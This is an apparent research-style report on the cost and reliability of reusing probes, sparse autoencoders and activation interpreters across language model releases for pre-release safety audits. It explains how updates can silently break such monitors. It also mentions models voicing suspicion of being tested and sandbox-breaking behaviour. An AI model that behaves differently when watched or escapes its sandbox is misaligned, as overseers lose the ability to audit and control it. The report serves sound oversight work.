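# Reusing interpretability tools across model releases: costs, savings and risks for audits

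## What the tools are and why a model update can break them

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Its main practical use in AI safety is auditing language models before release. Auditors inspect a model's internal computation for signs of harmful intent, deception or a suspicion of being tested, because these may not show in the text the model writes. Researchers fit the tools to the internals of one model, but developers now change or replace their models every few weeks. When a new model arrives, auditors have to decide whether to keep the tools that worked well on the old model, correct them or start again.

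### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, usually thousands long. This list is the activation (h below). It encodes what the model has computed about the text so far, such as its language, its topic and the likely next word, but a person can't understand it by reading the raw numbers. The activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a property such as "this request is harmful" as a direction in that space.

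A **probe** is a small classifier, usually linear, that detects one property. Its score is

w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products", and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A positive score counts as a detection. To find w and b, researchers collect activations with known labels (y = 1 for harmful, y = 0 for harmless), turn the score into a probability with the logistic function σ, and minimise the average of

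−y log σ(w·h + b) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·h + b))

which grows large when the probe is confidently wrong. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe is cheap, but it detects only what somebody thought to collect labels for.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out, an encoder first computes a code z, and a decoder then rebuilds the activation from it:

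z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code z has one entry per direction in the dictionary, and nearly all of its entries should be zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises codes with many or large entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI prefer a variant that keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

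Each column of W_dec is one direction. A feature is a direction together with a label that describes what the direction responds to. A person or another model adds the label later, after looking at the texts on which the feature is strongest, and the label can be wrong from the start. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automated scoring method gave high marks to the explanation that it responded to "stop" anywhere.

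The common measure of a dictionary's quality is variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error of always guessing the average activation. A stricter test is to replace the model's activations with the reconstruction as it runs and measure how well it still predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million directions, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute. So a dictionary loses a good deal even on the model it was made for, and any loss from a model update adds to that.

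An **activation-to-text interpreter** is a language model that researchers train to describe another model's activations in words. One activation goes in, and a few short paragraphs of English come out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs at Anthropic from two modified copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of a token, and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and has to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction lands close to the original, on the theory that a description from which one can rebuild the activation must contain much of its information. The pairs reach a variance explained of 0.6 to 0.8. (An older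 design, the activation oracle, instead learns to answer questions about activations from cases where researchers already have the answer.)

The descriptions are pleasant to read, which can make readers trust them too much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they contain plainly false claims about the input text, such as that the text mentions a particular king when it only refers to his dynasty. The theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

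### How a rotation breaks a probe

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. In the old model, the first number represents intent (2 for harmful, −2 for harmless) and the second represents language (1 for French, −1 for English). A probe for harmful intent can then use w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so its score is the first number.

Now the developer trains a new model that represents the same facts, but with the whole space rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. A point at (x, y) in the old model is at (−y, x) in the new one.

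| Request | Old activation | Score in old model | New activation | Score of the unchanged probe | Score of a probe turned with the space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, French | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| Harmful, English | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless, French | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless, English | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |

The unchanged probe now flags everything in English and passes everything in French, so its AUROC for harmful intent has dropped from 1 to 0.5. No information has been lost, and rotating w by the same quarter-turn, to (0, 1), restores the old scores exactly. This works in any number of dimensions, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h for any rotation R.

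The new model can also behave exactly like the old one. If the next layer used to multiply h by a matrix M, it can now multiply Rh by MRᵀ. Since RᵀR leaves a vector unchanged, the result is still Mh. A behavioural test would then show no difference between the two models, even though the auditor's probe has stopped working.

Smaller turns are harder to notice. In this example, the unchanged probe classifies all four requests correctly up to a turn of about 63 degrees. At 60 degrees, AUROC is still a perfect 1, but the score of the harmful French request has shrunk from 2 to 0.13. Because AUROC stays at 1 until the first errors appear, an auditor can see the problem coming only by tracking the scores as well.

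If the update had instead shifted every activation by (−3, 0), the harmful requests would score −1 and the harmless ones −5, so the probe would flag none of them. AUROC would still be 1, because the harmful requests would still score higher than the harmless ones, and setting b to 3 would fully repair the probe. A good AUROC on the new model therefore doesn't show that the old alarm threshold still works.

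A dictionary for the toy model could have four directions, one each way along both axes, labelled "harmful", "harmless", "French" and "English". After the quarter-turn, it would still reconstruct every activation perfectly, but every label would be wrong. For example, a harmful French request would register as "harmless" and "French". Real dictionaries would usually give more warning. They may use only a few directions at a time, so an activation that has turned tends to fall between them, and variance explained drops. This drop is a useful warning sign because anyone can compute variance explained on the new model without labelled examples, whereas a probe has no such built-in check. But variance explained can stay high even when the labels no longer hold.

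Actual updates do more than rotate the space. They can also stretch it, merge directions that used to be separate, or add new directions for which an old dictionary has no feature. A pure rotation is the least damaging case, because everything the tool used to detect is still present in the model.

### Updates, from small to large

How much an update is likely to change a model depends mostly on what the developer did, and the usual kinds of update can be roughly ranked by how much change to expect.

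Compression changes the model's computation least. The developer stores the same weights with fewer bits, or deletes those that matter little, while trying to preserve the computation. This adds some error to each activation, but the directions should stay roughly the same.

The next kind of update is fine-tuning with a small adapter. The developer freezes the original weights and trains only a few small matrices added beside them. This can change behaviour sharply on some topic while leaving most of the space unchanged.

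Further post-training normally changes all the weights. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning on human or AI feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after pre-training, and reports tests on several snapshots, or copies of the weights saved at different points in training, only some of which had safety training. Anthropic found that different snapshots were strong in different areas of dangerous capability, so the model auditors are examining can change well before release.

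A new pre-training run changes the model most. The developer starts again from random weights, so nothing makes a direction in the new model represent what it did in the old one. If the new activations are 8,000 numbers long and the old w has 4,000, the score w·h is undefined.

This order reflects typical distance, and there will be exceptions. Harsh compression could well change activations more than a light adapter does. Distance is also a poor measure of danger. An adapter that teaches a model to lie about one subject hardly changes the model on average, but it may create the kind of problem that audits are meant to find.

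After any of these updates, an auditor can reuse, adapt or rebuild an old tool. **Reusing** it means applying it unchanged. **Adapting** it means correcting it or continuing its training on the new model, for example by resetting b or by starting from the old dictionary and training on new activations for a while. **Rebuilding** it means training a new tool from scratch, which for a dictionary requires new labels as well as expensive training. A tool is **stale** when its readings have become less accurate because the model changed. Reusing a tool that isn't stale costs almost nothing, but it is hard to find out whether a tool is stale.

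### What an audit asks of the tools

An audit has to detect problems that people already know to look for. Probes suit this job, and auditors can at least measure how well an old probe works on a new model if they have fresh labelled examples from that model.

It also has to find concerns that nobody listed. Early snapshots of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their interpreter to these transcripts, and the descriptions kept returning to the idea that the user was really a native speaker of the other language. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English and left the responses in the original language. It is hard to imagine anyone training a probe for this in advance. Discovery of this kind leans on the breadth of the tool, so an old dictionary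 with gaps is a worse handicap here than in a search for a known problem. (A joint dictionary, or crosscoder, which researchers train on two models at once to separate shared features from model-specific ones, is one way to look for those gaps.)

An audit may also compare a model with its previous release, for example to find out whether post-training made it more deceptive or just better at noticing tests. Using the old tool on both models removes one source of difference. But if a "deception" feature is half as active in the new model, the new model may be more honest, or the feature's direction may have changed, so that a dictionary that still fits the old model detects only half as much of the deception feature in the new one. Rebuilding the dictionary doesn't resolve this by itself, because the new features may not match the old ones one to one.

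Behavioural tests can't be counted on to fill the gap. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their conduct in real use harder to predict. This covers only suspicion the models put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their interpreter to look for unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6. The readings indicated it more often in test transcripts than in real traffic, as one would expect if they track something real, but the researchers had no ground truth to check them against.

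### The pace of releases

Anthropic's releases leave little time between models. Anthropic announced Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025 (*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, 2025), and Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Opus 4.7 came next, then Opus 4.8 on May 28, the date of MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.8 With Gains in Coding and Honesty* (2026). Anthropic announced Opus 5 on July 24, 57 days later (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and Opus 5.5 on September 22, 60 days after that (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). It also announced Sonnet 5 on June 30 (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026) and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (*Claude Platform release notes*).

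Other developers release models at a similar pace. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* lists seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released between November 9 and 18. All seven are closed, so only the developer or an evaluator with special access can obtain their activations.

Product names don't reliably show how many sets of tools an auditor needs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one set should serve for both. But Help Net Security reports that when Fable's safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answers instead. Monitoring model internals across all of Fable's traffic would therefore require tools for three models. According to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*, the weights behind OpenAI's tier names can also change, whereas Anthropic uses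 fixed model identifiers.

A version number also doesn't show which kind of update took place, though there are indirect signs. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on public web data up to May 2025, while TecAdmin gives Fable 5.2 a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so there must have been a good deal of training on newer text between them. The dates alone can't settle whether that was a new pre-training run or a long continuation of an old one, and the difference could determine whether an old dictionary still works. New pre-training runs seem to be rarer and planned in advance. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has moved the start of its next one from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards first.

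An audit team building new tools for each Opus model since May would have had about eight weeks per model to gather activations, train the tools, label them and check the results. It would have had less time for a pre-release audit, because the team would need the tools before the release date and the weights may still change until shortly before then.

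## Gemma Scope: what a full set of dictionaries costs

The case for keeping an old dictionary depends on the resources needed to train a new one, which developers rarely disclose. The most detailed public accounts come from Google DeepMind, which has twice trained large collections of dictionaries for its open-weight Gemma models and released them for free as Gemma Scope.

### Two collections for two generations of Gemma

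The first collection, for the Gemma 2 models, came out in July 2024. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionaries for three sites in every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters: the output of the attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both sublayers add their results. The smaller model has 26 layers and the larger one 42, which gives 204 sites, and two dictionary sizes per site make 408 dictionaries. With some extras, including dictionaries for a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter version, the collection has more than 30 million features.

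Producing the full set of dictionaries took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement accompanying the paper. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to disk.

The 15% figure compares the compute used for dictionaries on all the Gemma 2 models with the compute used to train only Gemma 2 9B, so the dictionaries for the 9B model alone took a smaller share. The training figure also leaves out the compute used to produce distillation labels, the predictions of a larger model from which Gemma 2 9B learned. The percentage wouldn't carry over to a frontier model, either. Training the same model on ten times as much text takes roughly ten times as much compute, but training its dictionaries needn't take any more.

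The second collection, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind reports in its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters to produce the collection. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), gives neither number and no total for computing. The trillion is plausible because the collection contains thousands of dictionaries, and *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) counts about 1.07 billion parameters in a single dictionary of 131,000 features for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

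The new collection takes up about five times as much storage as the 2024 one. It covers more models and adds tools that span several layers. Some of these tools are also called crosscoders, but they join layers of one model, not two models. In a naive implementation, the computation for such a tool grows with the square of the number of layers, because each layer's features help reconstruct many other layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced this to roughly linear growth by skipping inactive features. They also shortened training by starting the multi-layer tools from finished single-layer dictionaries.

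Building the dictionaries also takes time. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, so outside researchers waited nine months for the tools. That is much longer than the eight weeks between recent Opus releases, though DeepMind had no audit deadline to meet and a publication date only roughly indicates how long the work took.

### Dictionaries for the chat models

Each Gemma 3 model comes in a pre-trained version and an instruction-tuned version, which is the chat model produced by post-training. To make dictionaries for the instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues at DeepMind started from each dictionary for the corresponding pre-trained model and continued training it on activations from the instruction-tuned one. They took user prompts from two public chat collections and generated the responses with the Gemma models.

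Gemma Scope 2 reports that starting from the old dictionary "accelerates convergence", makes it easier to hit the intended number of active features, and allows direct comparison of the old and new dictionaries. It doesn't report how many tokens, hours or chips this saved. The paper is therefore good evidence that a well-resourced team prefers adaptation after post-training, but auditors can't use it to estimate how much they would save.

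Gemma Scope 1 offers no discount to measure either. Its dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B cover only three layers, and DeepMind trained them on 4 or 8 billion tokens each, as many as the corresponding dictionaries for the pre-trained model. (How well the pre-trained model's dictionaries already worked on the chat model is the subject of the next section.)

Adaptation can also add a new expense. A model processes existing text many tokens at a time but generates responses one token at a time, so collecting activations from new chats takes more computing time than collecting them from existing documents.

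### Collecting the activations

To train a dictionary, researchers first run the model over a great deal of text and record its activations. For one site in Gemma 2 9B, where an activation is 3,584 numbers long, 8 billion tokens at 2 bytes per number take up

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 2 bytes ≈ 57 terabytes.

DeepMind stored each number in 4 bytes, which doubles this to 115 terabytes. That agrees with the roughly 100 tebibytes per site that Lieberum and colleagues report. They put the total for all sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models at about 17 pebibytes.

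Researchers usually train several dictionaries on the same site, with different sizes and settings, and storing the activations saves them from running the model again for each one. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. An auditor repeating the last release's recipe may already know the right settings, and would then gain nothing from storing the activations instead of feeding them straight into training and discarding them.

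A dictionary for an updated model needs new activations, collected by running the text through that model. The stored activations from the old model remain useful for comparing the two releases.

Collecting activations has become much faster, at least by one company's account. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools commercially, modified an inference server (software that runs large models efficiently for many users) so that it also saves activations. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Ten machines with eight GPUs each, processing 14,000 tokens a second per machine, took six hours, and the compressed result filled about 33 terabytes. Goodfire says a more naive approach would take close to a week on the same hardware. The faster run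 used 480 GPU-hours, which a serious audit team could manage if it had access to the weights.

### Training the dictionaries

Lieberum and colleagues report that when they trained a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, each step took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips and used 4,096 activations. Training on eight billion tokens therefore takes about 1.95 million steps, or a little over 24 hours. At that speed, training one such dictionary for each of the model's 126 sites would take the same eight chips about four months. A thousand chips could finish in about a day if the disks could supply each run with more than a gibibyte per second.

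DeepMind released several versions of each dictionary with different numbers of active features, so Gemma Scope 1 has over 2,000 dictionaries in total. An auditor could do without most of them.

Other groups have economised by leaving out some layers or sites. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries at Alibaba for three Qwen3 chat models on 14 GPUs. They covered three sites in every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only the residual stream in the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They call a comprehensive collection for a large model "highly resource-intensive". *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, but only the residual stream.

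### Labelling the features

A newly trained dictionary still needs its labels, which a language model usually writes. The price per feature, as *Semantic Regexes* (2025) sets it out, is

P_in × (T_prompt + T_feature) + P_out × T_out

where P_in and P_out are the prices per token of input and output, T_prompt is the length of the fixed instructions, T_feature the length of the example texts, and T_out the length of the description. For a GPT-2 dictionary of about 25,000 features this comes to about $65 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o.

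Checking the descriptions can cost more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features, with $5 for the descriptions and $45 for scoring them. In another method, an agent tests its own description on new texts and revises it four times. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that this costs $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o-mini and under $0.13 with frontier models.

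Scaled up to one dictionary of 131,072 features and to the 30 million of Gemma Scope 1, these prices give:

| Method | Per feature | One dictionary | 30 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description, GPT-4o-mini (*Semantic Regexes*) | $0.0026 | $340 | $78,000 |
| Agent with revisions, GPT-4o-mini (*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*) | $0.006 | $790 | $180,000 |
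| One description, GPT-4o (*Semantic Regexes*) | $0.044 | $5,700 | $1.3 million |
| Description and scoring (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*) | $0.093 | $12,000 | $2.8 million |
| Agent with revisions, frontier model (*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*) | under $0.13 | under $17,000 | under $3.9 million |

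The last two columns are extrapolations, and language model prices change quickly. But labelling one dictionary is affordable with any of these methods, while carefully labelling a full collection costs millions. An auditor can avoid most of that cost by labelling only the features that activate in suspicious transcripts.

Spending more won't produce a label for every feature, because the labelling model needs examples of text that activates the feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers ran a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,000 features over 10 million tokens of web text, and 15% of the features, nearly 20,000, never became active. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, the share fell to 1%. The features that remain inactive on ordinary text may well include some that an auditor would care about.

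### Validating the result

Variance explained takes minutes to compute. Broader tests, of whether the features correspond to recognisable concepts and whether changing them changes the model's behaviour as expected, take longer. *SAEBench* (2025) is a set of eight such tests. Together they need 110 minutes on one consumer GPU for a dictionary of 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, plus about two and a half hours of preparation that further dictionaries can share. (The accompanying text gives lower totals, 65 and 107 minutes. The gap is 45 minutes in both cases, exactly what the table allots to a single test, RAVEL.)

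Validation takes longer on larger models. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that six tests take 54 minutes per dictionary on Gemma 2 2B and 138 minutes on Gemma 2 9B, using two data-centre GPUs. At the 9B rate, validating two dictionaries at each of that model's 126 sites would take 580 hours, or 24 days, on one two-GPU machine.

Validation can take more GPU time than training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 48 hours on an H100, a common data-centre GPU, for training a panel of language-model dictionaries, and 500 to 650 hours for testing them. The testing covered 244 intermediate states of 16 dictionaries, with six tests each, at 20 to 27 minutes per test. An auditor who tests only the finished dictionary needs a small fraction of the total testing time.

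The quality of the dictionaries these hours produce is less certain. Both Gemma Scope papers acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable way to measure it. A dictionary can also do well on general tests and still lack a good feature for the specific behaviour being audited.

### Why an audit may pay much less

Gemma Scope is a poor guide to the cost of one audit, because few audits need a dictionary at every site. Lieberum and colleagues consider full coverage essential for tracing a computation from layer to layer. An audit that looks for features linked to deception or test awareness may need a dictionary at only one well-chosen layer, and Anthropic has used single-layer dictionaries in its release audits.

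Based on the figures above, one wide dictionary for Gemma 2 9B requires 57 to 115 terabytes of activations, a day of training on eight old chips, a few hundred to several thousand dollars for labels and a few hours of tests. Training, storage and labelling shrink in proportion to the number of sites. But the auditor has to run the model over the same 8 billion tokens whether recording one layer or all of them, although the run can stop at the last layer needed.

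Auditors who do want every layer can share dictionaries between neighbouring layers, whose activations tend to be similar. Ghilardi and colleagues measure the angle between the activations of different layers, sort the layers into groups, and train one dictionary per group. If C is the cost of collecting activations, T the cost of training one dictionary, L the number of layers and G the number of groups, the total falls from C + LT to C + GT, a saving of

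1 − (C + GT) / (C + LT)

Training one dictionary for each of 12 groups, rather than for each of 24 layers, saves 50% of the compute if collecting activations takes none, but 40% if it takes as much as training six dictionaries. On three small models of up to a billion parameters, Ghilardi and colleagues cut training compute by up to half, with a slight loss of accuracy. The grouped dictionaries did slightly better than smaller dictionaries trained for every layer with the same total compute. On the largest model, they left 18.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 18.8%. Grouping also leaves fewer features to label and test. It is not yet known whether it works as well in models a hundred times larger.

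Training with less precise numbers also saves memory and time, though the main evidence again comes from a company's own work. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* reports that a low-precision recipe for a dictionary of 262,000 features needs 45% of the memory and runs 1.41 times as fast. The recipe stores the weights in 16 bits and the training algorithm's running averages for each parameter in 8 bits. Goodfire also trained a dictionary of a million features on a single H100, but only for 200 steps, to show that it fits.

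Goodfire found no measurable difference between low-precision and full-precision dictionaries on a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks. But on the first token of each text, where activations are unusually large and which Goodfire had excluded from training, the low-precision dictionaries had 23 times the error of the full-precision ones. A different rounding method reduced this to about twice the full-precision error. Auditors look for rare events, so a saving that increases error on rare inputs, which the usual benchmark doesn't detect, needs a separate check.

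Training an ordinary SAE twice from different random starting values produces two partly different sets of features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces ConSDL, a method that produces more consistent dictionaries, which would help carry labels from one build to the next. ConSDL takes more compute to train than an ordinary SAE because it searches for the best code for each activation step by step, while an SAE computes the code in one pass. The search takes up about 69% of the training time and is also needed to apply the finished dictionary.

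### Adding up the cost over several releases

Suppose an auditor has to cover n releases in a row. Let B be the full cost of building a tool, from collection to validation. Let V be the cost of checking whether an old tool still works on a new release, q the chance that it fails the check, and A the cost of adapting it if it does. Rebuilding for every release costs

nB

Building once and then keeping the tool costs, on average,

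B + (n − 1)(V + qA)

because each release after the first requires a check, and a share q of them also requires an adaptation.

For example, with five releases, V = 0.05B, A = 0.5B and q = 0.4, rebuilding the tool for each release costs 5B. Keeping it costs B + 4 × (0.05B + 0.4 × 0.5B) = B + 4 × 0.25B = 2B, a saving of 60%.

These inputs are assumptions. A matches the roughly 50% saving researchers have reported from starting with another model's dictionary. V is the right order of magnitude for a wide dictionary, given that a day on eight chips is about 195 chip-hours and the six tests on Gemma 2 9B take under five GPU-hours. The Gemma Scope papers don't establish a value for q, which depends on the kind of update.

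| Change to the example | Cost of keeping the tool over five releases |
|---|---|
| None | 2B |
| Adapting costs as much as rebuilding (A = B) | 2.8B |
| Every check fails (q = 1) | 3.2B |
| Checks are ten times as expensive (V = 0.5B) | 3.8B |
| Every check fails and adapting costs as much as rebuilding | 5.2B |

Keeping the tool saves resources whenever V + qA is less than B. In the last row, V + qA exceeds B, so the auditor would have done better to skip the checks and rebuild each time. The time spent on checks matters most for tools that are quick to build. A single-layer dictionary may take only hours to build, and if testing it properly takes nearly as long, reusing it saves little.

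The formula also assumes that q stays the same across releases. If an auditor keeps an unchanged tool through several updates, small changes in the model can add up, so a tool that passed its check on three releases could be more likely to fail on the fourth.

The formula leaves out the harm of a missed behaviour. Let m be the chance, per release, that the kept tool passes its check but misses a dangerous behaviour that a rebuilt tool would have caught, and let H be the cost of that miss. Keeping the tool is then cheaper only if V + qA + mH is less than B. In the example, V + qA is 0.25B, so the expected harm, mH, must be less than 0.75B per release. If m is 1%, a miss that costs more than 75 times as much as a new tool cancels the saving. For a single-layer dictionary on a widely used model, that isn't a large sum. The check can't be used to estimate m, because these misses occur only with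 tools that have passed it.

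## Base-model dictionaries applied to chat and compressed models

How much an auditor saves by keeping a dictionary depends on how often it still works after an update. Researchers have studied this most for compression and for the post-training that turns a base model into a chat model. Neither normally changes the number of dimensions in the activations, so an auditor can at least apply the old dictionary and test how well it works.

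### The splicing test

In July 2024, Kissane and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. They used web text to train a dictionary on a middle layer of each model's residual stream, then applied each dictionary to the other version of the same model.

Their main measure was a splicing test. The model processes a text as usual up to the chosen layer. There the researchers replace each activation h with the dictionary's reconstruction ĥ, and the remaining layers continue from ĥ. If the reconstruction lacks something those layers need, the model predicts the next token less well and its loss rises. To put the rise on a scale, researchers also measure the loss when zeros replace the activation:

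loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_clean)

A value of 1 means that splicing did no harm, and 0 means that it did as much harm as deleting the activation.

For Mistral's chat model, L_clean was 1.70 and L_zero was 10.37. The base model's dictionary gave almost the same spliced loss as the chat model's own dictionary, though it used more active features per token. Results for Qwen were similar. On about 50 chat instructions and Mistral's responses to them, both dictionaries reconstructed activations less well than on web text, but the base model's dictionary was still about as good as the chat model's on prediction loss.

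Loss recovered can be high even when splicing in a dictionary makes the model's predictions much worse. With Mistral's numbers, a spliced loss of 2.00 would count as 96.5% recovered, although a rise of 0.30 seriously reduces predictive ability. The score uses deleting the activation as its baseline, which Kissane and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Comparing the old and new dictionaries is therefore more informative than either score alone.

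### Where the old dictionaries failed

Kissane and colleagues had to exclude some tokens to get these results. Fewer than 1% of activation vectors are far longer than the rest, and the dictionaries reconstructed these badly in the model they weren't trained on. In Mistral's chat model, nearly all of these long vectors came from newlines or the start-of-text marker. Later tokens draw information from earlier ones, so one bad reconstruction at the start can spoil the predictions for everything after it.

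An auditor can't always ignore such tokens. Researchers who study refusal often read the activation at the last token before the response, which in Gemma 2's chat format is a newline.

On Gemma v1 2B, the transfer failed even without the outliers. When Kissane and colleagues spliced the base model's dictionary into the chat model during the chat model's own responses, the loss rose from 0.32 to 19.45. Replacing the activations with zeros raised it only to 12.73, so the base model's dictionary did more harm than deleting the layer's output. The chat model's own dictionary recovered 97% of the loss. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to the unusually large distance between the base and chat models' weights. An auditor with both sets of weights can compute this distance before running any text.

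A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, measured the distance between activations instead. For a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics, the average cosine similarity to the base model's activations was 0.96 (1 means the same direction), and the base dictionary's variance explained fell only from 0.68 to 0.58. For a Python fine-tune of Gemma v1's chat model, the similarity was 0.67 and variance explained fell from 0.97 to −10.27, far worse than always guessing the average activation. These results fit the distance explanation, but two models are too few to establish a reliable cutoff.

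High similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning isn't enough to show that a dictionary can be reused. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task and applied the original dictionaries. At layer 22 of 26, the activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the codes that the widest dictionary produced from them had a similarity of only 0.56.

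Two activations can have a high cosine similarity even when a feature is active in one and off in the other. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because the large first number dominates the score. If the second number represents harmful intent, the sign change reverses its meaning, and a feature that detects positive values of that number switches off.

The layer also matters. At layer 7 of the same model, Chopra found a code similarity of 0.87. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares base and chat dictionaries on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over several passes. Inserting either dictionary into the chat model had nearly the same effect, except at the deepest layer. An auditor who wants to reuse a dictionary across releases may do better with a middle layer than a late one, if the behaviour being audited is visible there.

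### A short fine-tuning of the old dictionary

Kissane and colleagues also continued training Mistral's base dictionary on 5 million activations from the chat model, compared with the 800 million used to train a chat dictionary from scratch. The adapted dictionary matched the one trained from scratch on reconstruction and prediction loss and used fewer features per token. It also handled the outlier tokens, so the researchers no longer had to filter them out. They hadn't tuned the settings, so better ones might further reduce the amount of training needed.

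If adaptation cost 1% of a full build instead of the 50% assumed earlier, keeping a tool over five releases would cost about 1.2 builds instead of 2. Nearly all of the extra 0.2 would go to checks. This estimate leaves out the cost of new labels. Kissane and colleagues didn't test whether the adapted features were as easy to interpret as those of the new dictionary, and an auditor who has to relabel them loses part of the saving. The researchers also adapted only the Mistral dictionary, which had mostly transferred before adaptation.

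In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), researchers trained two model families on their own output for five generations. Dictionaries trained on the original models fitted each generation less well than the last, so small changes accumulated. Fine-tuning these dictionaries removed most of the reconstruction gap, even where the unchanged dictionaries had performed worst.

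### Six newer models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and their chat versions, with two base models each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features at an early, a middle and a late layer of each base model. They measured unexplained variance on the base model with web text, then on the base model with chats, then on the chat model with chats. Changing the text and the weights one at a time separates their effects.

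Switching the base-model dictionaries from web text to chats raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. They did about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models. The chat-model dictionaries were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens each, compared with 2 billion for the base-model ones, so the gap might have been wider with equal training.

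The paper doesn't specify whether these percentages are relative changes or percentage points. For a dictionary that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, a 7% rise could bring that to 21.4% or 27%. An auditor might accept the first figure and reject the second.

Under either interpretation, most of the loss came from the text. An auditor could therefore prevent much of it by including chats when training the original dictionary. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pre-training data.

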